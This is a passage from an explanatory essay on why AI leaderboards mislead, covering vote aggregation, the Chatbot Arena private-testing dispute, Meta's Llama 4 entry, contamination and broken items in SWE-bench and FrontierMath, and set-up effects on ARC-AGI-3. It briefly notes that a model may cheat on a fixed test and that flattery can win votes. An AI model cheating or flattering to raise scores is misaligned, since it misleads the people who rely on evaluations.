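Hardt co-wrote *ImageNot* and both studies of equal practice, so much of the evidence on his claim comes from his own group. But the group has also published evidence against his position, since its work on practice gives one of the best reasons to distrust current leaderboards.

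### Many tests, one table

When tests rank models differently, organisers often combine the results into one table. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Every method of counting the votes has some weakness, and a common one is that including a model with no chance of winning can change which model comes first.

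Suppose an organiser compares models A and B on three tests. Scores vary more on some tests than on others, so the organiser rescales each test to give the worst model 0 and the best 100, then averages the results. Later the organiser adds a weak model, C, to the table.

| Test | A | B | C | A and B rescaled, without C | A and B rescaled, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 88 | 50 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 95 |
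| 2 | 70 | 69 | 50 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 95 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 and 100 | 50 and 100 |
| Average | 73 | 79 | 47 | 67 and 33 | 83 and 97 |

Without model C, model A beats model B by 67 to 33. With C in the table, B wins by 97 to 83, although C came last on every test and neither A nor B changed. Without C, A's one-point lead on test 2 counted for as much as B's 20-point lead on test 3. C's low scores stretched the scale, so A's small leads counted for less.

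A plain average of the original scores would put B first with or without C, but the test with the widest gaps can decide the result alone. If someone replaced nine tenths of the answer key for test 3 with random answers, B would still lead on that test, but by about 2 points instead of 20, and A would have the higher average. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) makes the related objection that a plain average treats all measures as the same kind, and proposes voting rules that let users combine the tests according to their own priorities.

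Another option is to ignore the scores and count how often each model beats the others. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tests. Two of the models, call them A and B, tie on 10 wins each, though A beats B on six of the nine tests. When a fourth model is added, without changing the order of the first three on any test, A has 16 wins and B has 19.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns any method that combines rankings of three or more models and has to work whatever those rankings are. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

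- If every test puts X above Y, the combined table does too.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y in the table depends only on how the tests rank X and Y.

A method can avoid the theorem's result if the tests disagree only in limited ways. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies the case in which the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Researchers have to check whether each real benchmark follows such a pattern.

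Arrow's theorem leaves open how much these problems matter in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured them in 18 benchmarks that each combine several tests. They defined diversity as how differently a benchmark's tests rank models, and sensitivity as the most they could shift the final ranking by making irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models or random labels. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. An organiser could get perfect stability by repeating one test many times, or maximum diversity by using tests that rank models at random. No real benchmark balanced stability and diversity better than a simple mixture of these two extremes.

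Because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, an ordinary new entrant would usually disturb the ranking less. Even so, the trade-off weakens the common argument that large combined benchmarks give more trustworthy rankings because they cover more abilities. Combining tests changes the ranking much only if the tests disagree, and the order then depends partly on how the organiser combines them.

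### From leaderboards to real use

Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which model will do their own work best. Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that rankings show this, though they did not test models in people's jobs. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from Chatbot Arena. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and the ranking of the models changed with the kind of prompt, so a novelist who follows the overall ranking is relying heavily on the preferences of programmers. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these cases, though the two answers often hardly differed.

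*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that preferences between two models were more one-sided among votes that shared a language and a type of task than in groups of votes chosen at random. When a leaderboard combines votes across languages and tasks, opposite preferences can cancel out, and two models that suit different people may look equally good for everyone.

Rankings of AI agents also hide differences between individual tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 systems and found that a single factor explained 67.1% of the variation in their scores on whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% of the variation on individual tasks. Some of this difference is expected, because averaging over many tasks reduces chance variation. But a company choosing an agent for one particular job can't rely much on an average score.

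Organisers can at least report how firm their rankings are. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) ranked 21 speech recognition models on 50 languages, then resampled the test data 5,000 times to see how often the order changed. When only the speakers varied, 201 of the 210 pairs of models kept their order in at least 97.5% of the samples. When the languages varied too, the number fell to 183, but the top model stayed first in 99% of the samples. Readers can therefore tell that the leader would probably stay first and that some closely ranked models could change places. The calculation applies only to speech like that in the test, and recordings from a noisy hospital ward might produce a different order.

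A field experiment could settle whether leaderboard rankings hold in real workplaces. Researchers would choose perhaps ten models, including some that are close together on the main leaderboards, and record their ranks. Several workplaces, such as a software company, a hospital and a translation agency, would then randomly assign each incoming task to one of the models, without telling the staff which. The researchers would agree beforehand on what counts as success, such as whether a translation goes out without corrections. In a second round, engineers at each workplace would adapt every model with the same data and budget, to test whether rankings by potential predict results better.

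Such an experiment would need about 200 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 80% and 82%, it would need about 6,000. Hardt's claim would hold if the leaderboard order matched the order in most workplaces, including for models with similar scores. If each workplace had its own reliable order, the critics would be right that a general ranking is a poor guide to particular work.

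## Whether a top place can be won without a better model: the Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena's visitors ask their own questions, so the leaderboard has no fixed test for a company to practise on. In April 2025 a group of researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, argued that a few large companies could still win high places without better models, by trying many versions in private, publishing only the best score, and collecting more of the visitors' questions than anyone else. Arena's organisers rejected much of the criticism. The dispute mattered because people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores, as the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

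### From votes to ratings

Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues also asked experts to judge some of the answers, and the experts largely agreed with the visitors.

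A table of winning percentages would flatter any model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses Bradley-Terry ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses while allowing for the strength of its opponents. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the estimated chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A model's expected share of votes against a rival depends only on the gap between their ratings. A model that leads by 17 points should win about 52% of votes, one that leads by 100 points about 64%, and one that leads by 400 points about 91%.

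A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% of its votes against C. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1, or a rating gap of about 70 points. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, so A should beat C 69% of the time (odds of 2.25 to 1), even if no visitor has compared them.

This shortcut depends on four assumptions. A single number has to describe a model's strength against every opponent, which fails if A writes better poems and C writes better code. The mix of questions has to stay the same, or all the models have to keep competing as it changes. Some chain of comparisons has to connect every pair of models. Finally, the votes behind a rating have to be a fair sample of the votes the model would receive, which they aren't if a company hides its unlucky results.

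Arena also gets uneven numbers of votes for different pairs of models. If A has met B ten times as often as it has met C, Arena gives each vote between A and B a tenth of the weight of a vote between A and C. This stops the most frequent pairings from dominating the ratings, but it can't make up for missing votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that used several rating systems to predict votes the researchers had held back. Bradley-Terry ratings could be accurate only when every model had about the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven.

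Every rating has a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in the votes. Arena now uses these intervals to show the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have. Suppose A has a rating of 1500 ± 8, B of 1495 ± 10 and C of 1475 ± 5. The ranges for A and B overlap, so either could be first, and Arena gives both a rank spread of 1 to 2. C's range lies entirely below both, so C is third. The table still lists A above B, and A's developer can announce that it came first.

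### Twenty-seven private versions

In late 2024 researchers at Cohere noticed that Arena showed visitors one of their models less often than its commercial rivals. They asked why, and learned during the discussions that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then audited about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

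Arena's published data leave out unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it, and attributed it to a company if it named that company consistently. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about pictures. They also counted ten from Google, one from Reka, a small startup, and none from universities.

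The method is approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a big launch, so companies with launches at other times may have tested more models than were counted. Singh and colleagues found indirect signs that the practice began earlier. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI replaced it on 20 November, and Google returned with another version the next day. Google probably could not have developed a new leading model in a week unless it had been testing several versions side by side.

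### The luck of the best version

A company that publishes only its best score can benefit from luck even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it tests M such versions. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, which follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ (the noise). Let X be the luck of the version that scores highest. For any positive number t,

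exp(t · E[X]) ≤ E[exp(tX)] ≤ M · exp(t²σ²/2)

where E means the average over many repetitions. The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. For the second, the winner's exponential can't exceed the sum of all M exponentials, each of which averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

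E[X] ≤ (ln M)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln M)/σ, so

E[X] ≤ σ√(2 ln M)

This is an upper limit, and the exact average is somewhat lower. With a noise of 10 points, the numbers are:

| Versions tested | Limit from the formula | Exact average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 21.5 points | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 25.7 points | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 28.0 points | 22.5 points |

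With 27 equally good versions, the company can expect to publish a rating about 20 points too high. The rating would imply that the model wins 53% of votes against an equally good rival, when it really wins 50%. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5 points.

More votes reduce the gain. When a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well established, the noise in its rating is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 5 after 4,800.

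Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that the original paper left the intervals out. The paper's latest version includes them, and they do overlap. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap therefore doesn't indicate a problem with the ratings. But this does not answer the complaint that a company that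 sees both scores can publish 1069 and withhold 1052.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the 38-point gap between the two larger models. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but if the models were equally good and their errors were independent, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time. The higher-scoring model was probably better, at least in the opinion of Arena's visitors.

### How large the advantage is

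Both sides simulated private testing and got very different results. In the latest simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 versions scores about 50 points above the average. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises an earlier simulation that produced a larger gain, and explains that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

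The estimates differ largely because Arena simulated identical versions, while Singh and colleagues simulated versions of differing quality. Arena's 11 points are therefore pure luck. The formula for noise gives a similar answer, about 14 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, though real votes would vary a little less than it assumes because some are ties. When versions differ in quality, the measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points for the best of 20 to score 50 points above average. If noise had a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen version would on average be about 43 points better than the rest, and only 7 points would be luck, because a much better version usually comes first without luck.

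LMArena considers the real part of the gain legitimate because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This is reasonable, since companies routinely compare unfinished versions, and if the one they release really is better, it deserves a higher place. But Arena only measures which version its own visitors prefer. Singh and colleagues also show, in another simulation, that a developer whose versions are weaker on average can overtake a stronger developer that submits only one model. In that case the published model has earned its place, but readers who judge the companies' research by the ranking would be misled.

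LMArena also argues that the part of a score that comes from luck soon disappears, because visitors keep voting after a model's release. New votes do reduce the error, but how quickly depends on how many there are. Suppose a model has 3,000 private votes that overstate its rating by 11 points, and Arena combines them with new ones. After 3,000 new votes, the rating would still be about 5.5 points too high, and it would take 30,000 new votes in total to reduce the error to one point. The company would have announced the model's rank on launch day, when there were hardly any new votes.

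### Who knew about private testing

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024. The LMSYS (2024) policy, written under the organisers' earlier name, does offer "preview testing" to commercial and open-source developers. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test multiple versions, which suggests that the old policy did not make this clear. Developers could benefit only if they knew multiple versions were allowed, and Cohere found out by asking.

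After that, Arena does not seem to have put Cohere at a disadvantage. LMArena says that from January 2025 it helped test nine unreleased Cohere models, including vision models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere versions between January and March, all for their own experiment.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard and would benefit from stricter limits on larger rivals. They disclosed this and published the code names of the private models so that companies could correct mistakes. Cohere's interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's stronger language, such as the charge that companies wilfully gamed the scores, but it does not affect the arithmetic of choosing the best score. Arena has an interest too, since its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue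 by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Unequal exposure

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with up to 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing the pairs of models for which another vote would reduce uncertainty the most, but Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena was doing this.

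LMArena says it showed the best models more often to improve the site for visitors, and that big companies tend to have several of the best models. Rules that LMArena (2025) published a month after the dispute gave a new model five times the usual weight until it had 3,000 votes, and a model in the top ten three times. This is a sensible way to run a free chatbot site, and it doesn't directly raise the favoured models' ratings, because Arena adjusts for how often it compares each pair. But those models get more precise ratings, and their makers see more of the visitors' questions.

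The two sides appeared to disagree about how much of this data went to open models. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which covered only fully open-source models, and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. In the latest version of their paper, Singh and colleagues report that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and 83 open-weight models received 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure. Google alone received 19.2%, and OpenAI alone received 20.4%.

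Singh and colleagues' evidence on removed models is more damaging to the ratings. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Open models disappeared more often (88% to 89%) than proprietary ones (80%). A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, and visitors' questions were changing. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was especially good in Russian might have been retired before many people asked it anything in Russian.

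To see whether this could change a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Visitors began with mostly the first kind of task and later moved to the second. When D retired halfway through, the final ranking of the four models differed from the ranking when D stayed. In another simulation, with seven models, restricting which models could be compared with each other put four of them in the wrong order. These simulations show that removals can distort the ratings, but not how much they distorted Arena's. LMArena partly conceded the point and promised to mark retired models publicly.

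### Training on visitors' questions

Frequent appearances also give a company that runs its own model for Arena more data, because it can record every question the model receives. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the questions when they submitted one private version and 19.4% when they submitted three. Developers who relied on another company to run their models could get at most 20% of the conversations involving those models, and only on request.

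Arena's questions are less new than they seem, so a company can prepare a model by training it on earlier ones. Among 197,217 short conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the questions in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the questions from December, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such practice helps by training three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their training data. Each copy answered 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test built from earlier Arena questions, and a version of GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

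| Share of Arena material | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena rather than general improvement.

LMArena points out that ArenaHard is not Arena, since it uses a fixed set of questions and is judged by a program instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues rely on a reported correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings. Models that do well on one therefore usually do well on the other, but training on Arena material might raise a model's score from the program more than its score from human voters. LMArena is right that nobody can convert the ArenaHard result into a gain on the real leaderboard.

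The evidence for overfitting is also incomplete. MMLU tests exam knowledge, so a model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on it. To tell overfitting from real improvement, researchers would need to recruit people who don't use Arena and have them compare the three copies on their own questions. If those people also preferred the third copy, Arena's conversations would be good training material, and the unfairness would lie in who receives them.

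### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, soon after testing its 27 private versions. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one of the 27 entered the public leaderboard in second place. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the same as the Maverick model that people could download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what they expected of developers. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard and promised to tighten their rules.

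Yann LeCun, who once kept the MNIST scores on his web page, discussed the launch with the Financial Times when he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. He admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He added that Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

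The Llama 4 episode is the clearest case of a company taking a high place with a model other than the one it released. Luck may have helped, but outsiders can't tell how much because the scores of the other 26 versions are not public. Most of the gain more likely came from customisation, since Meta had built the experimental version to please voters. By Arena's argument that a better version deserves its rank, second place was fair for that version. The harm came from attaching the rank to the name Llama 4, because a developer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one voters had rated.

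### Voters' taste and dishonest votes

A model can also gain votes through its style of answering. *VisionArena* (2024), which applied Arena's method to conversations about pictures, found that the highest-rated open model, InternVL2, ranked where it did largely because of its style rather than its ability. A company could exploit this with a single public version, so it is a different weakness from private testing.

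Arena can correct for such influences if it can measure them. It adds a term for each influence to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimates these terms together with the ratings. If the answer on the left wins 52% of the time between equally good models, for example, that advantage is equivalent to a lead of about 14 rating points, which the corrected formula attributes to the position instead of the model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. Votes in these chats favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model the visitor had already been talking to. Arena added corrections for both when it began counting the votes in May.

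Style is harder to correct for than an answer's position on the screen. Position doesn't affect quality, but extra length or a clear list sometimes improves an answer, so correcting for style may remove some real quality. In August 2025 Arena found that style had a different effect in web search than in ordinary chat, and used plain Bradley-Terry ratings for search while it investigated. Correcting for length and layout also wouldn't account for flattery, which Arena would have to measure separately.

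Some votes may be dishonest. Singh and colleagues cite several studies finding that people could distort a voting leaderboard cheaply, but they did not look for dishonest votes themselves. Outsiders can't easily find them because, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes, the published votes do not identify the voters, and one person may have cast many. Arena limits how often people can vote, screens out automated traffic and discards conversations that reveal a model's identity. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. These measures make manipulation harder, but they don't show how much still gets through.

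### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena still allows private testing. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer test multiple unreleased versions "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated maximum. Arena tests each version under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, or until the developer withdraws it, then gives the developer the results privately. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' proposal to ban developers from withdrawing scores. However, once it starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score.

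At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the noise would be about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high. As a safeguard, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the public release. In May 2025, the rule applied only when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and it required 2,000 new votes. The current policy covers every model first tested anonymously but does not specify how many new votes are enough.

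The rules against a repeat of Llama 4 are much firmer. A developer that wants a score published before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the released version.

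Arena has also changed how it selects models for comparison. Public models now usually have an equal chance of appearing, though Arena may adjust this to protect the leaderboard or improve the site. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave new and leading models as examples of those Arena might show more often, but the current version omits these examples. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must be between two public models, so up to 80% could involve an unreleased model. Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

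Outsiders may find the ratings harder to check than Arena promised in 2025, when it said that from July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under its 2026 policies, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", along with the code that calculates the ratings and a public list of retired models. The policies do not require Arena or the developer to disclose how many private versions preceded a published score, so readers who see a new model in first place still can't tell how much of its lead comes from selection among those versions.

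## What inflates scores on fixed tests

Scores on a benchmark with an answer key don't depend on votes, but they can still mislead. A model may have been trained on the answers, the questions may be faulty, companies may test their models under different conditions, and a model may cheat. Critics often group these problems together, although some affect who wins more than others.

A model's reported score can be treated as the score it would get on sound, unseen questions, under the same conditions as its rivals and without cheating, plus some distortion. If the distortion is the same for every model, every score is wrong but the ranking is right. If model A is really three points better than model B, B comes first only when its distortion exceeds A's by more than three points. Even a small difference in distortion can therefore change the ranking when two models are close.

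### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and each is a problem that the project's programmers have already fixed. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its changes must then pass all of the hidden tests, which run automatically. Some check that the problem is gone, and the rest check that everything else still works.

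Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers came to report their scores on it routinely when they announced new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), told other developers to stop too. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

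One reason was that many hidden tests were still unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests rejected any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for fixes that the description left out.

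That share of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and passed the rest would score 83.6%, so the leading models had little room left for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, since some of the tasks and their fixes had got into models' training data. A developer can search its training data for the test items, but outsiders can't, and a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. OpenAI looked for signs in the models' behaviour instead. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option that the task description did not clearly specify, yet GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the name of the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model's training data evidently included material published after the fix.

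OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question three models about every task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identification number, description, correct fix and hidden tests.
2. It questioned the model over 15 turns, adapting its approach to the replies, to find out whether the model could recall details it had not been given.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail the reply contained, and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
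4. In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a fix or parts of a description for some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced the corrected line of code when given only a task's number.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but it is a poor measure of how much they gained. The questioning also can't show that a model hadn't seen the answers, since it may have learned from an answer it can't recite. OpenAI reports that models did better on tasks they had seen, but gives no figure for correcting the scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks give a rough idea of the scale of the effect. They are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months, though GPT-5.2 may have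 solved some of them by guessing well.

Contamination can easily change how models rank, because each company collects and filters its own training data. On SWE-bench Verified, all the leading models probably shared some of the distortion, since the projects are public and widely discussed. OpenAI did not measure how much the distortion differed between models, so nobody knows whether the wrong model was ever in first place. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

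### Faulty questions

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a new audit suggested that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by researchers counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

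Faults in a coding benchmark can raise or lower scores. A test that requires a detail the task never stated fails good solutions, while a test that checks too little passes incomplete ones. The agents found that 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks had tests that checked too little, and the engineers found 9.4%. The agents also found other faults in about 23% of the tasks, most of which should have lowered scores. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Some models must have met requirements that the task did not properly state, either by guessing them or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in its predecessor.

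The errors in FrontierMath mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI built this set of mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found that about one in 20 needed correction. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the figure at 42% a month later, when Epoch AI released a corrected version.

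The list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 147, or 42%.

All scores rose on the corrected version, and the ranking stayed similar. According to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 35% to 73% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, new that week, scored 88%. Comparing that with GPT-5.5's old score would show a lead of 53 points, but the lead on the corrected version was 15.

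The errors had also made AI look closer to its limits than it was. Epoch AI pooled all its runs of the models it had tested and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. It guessed that even endless repetition would not get those models past 70%. The later audit left only 58% of the problems unchanged. The closeness of 57% and 58% may be partly a coincidence, because a model can sometimes work out what a badly worded problem was meant to ask, but errors in the problems probably explain much of the apparent ceiling.

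A faulty problem doesn't lower the score of a model that could not have solved it anyway, so faults lower the strongest models' scores most. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an example from January 2026. Epoch's marking program had been rejecting correct answers to one problem, and when Epoch marked it again, only GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gained points. A second problem was misstated. Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two points, so those two versions gained about four points on every model from another company.

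Faulty questions make a ranking less reliable even when they affect all models equally. Suppose 42% of the questions are faulty and every model fails them. Two models that would have scored 90% and 80% on a sound test would score about 52% and 46%. The better model's lead shrinks by 42%, but the random variation in the scores shrinks by only about 24%, because it falls with the square root of the number of working questions. The weaker model is therefore more likely to rank first by chance.

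### Different conditions for different models

A test set-up is the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget a model receives. Small changes to it can be hard to notice in a table. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each FrontierMath problem because models were increasingly running out. It then reran only some recent, strong models. Epoch also warned that OpenAI's FrontierMath scores might differ from its own because OpenAI had used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

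The best-documented dispute about set-ups concerns ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of how efficiently an agent adapts to something new. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score even if the agent finishes the game. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score only about 48%.

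In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI says the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official set-up. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

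ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up keeps the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. But it began to publish results from both kinds of set-up when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on an adapted set-up that kept its hidden reasoning, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The amount of reasoning that the testers requested also affected scores far more on the standard set-up (17.5% to 62.7%) than on the adapted one (96.7% to 99.9%).

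OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% score, which is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier. On the standard set-up, the gain was 55 points, which is still enormous. The other 37 points came from the change of conditions.

A change of set-up can also affect which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but OpenAI claimed that its two settings put Sol ahead, according to The Decoder. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, where it had also scored higher on the official set-up, so it can't be compared directly with Opus 5's figure. For November, the same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without labelling the set-ups. That gap is about two points, while the adapted set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. Readers would need to know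 that both models ran under the same conditions before treating GPT-6.2 as the better model.

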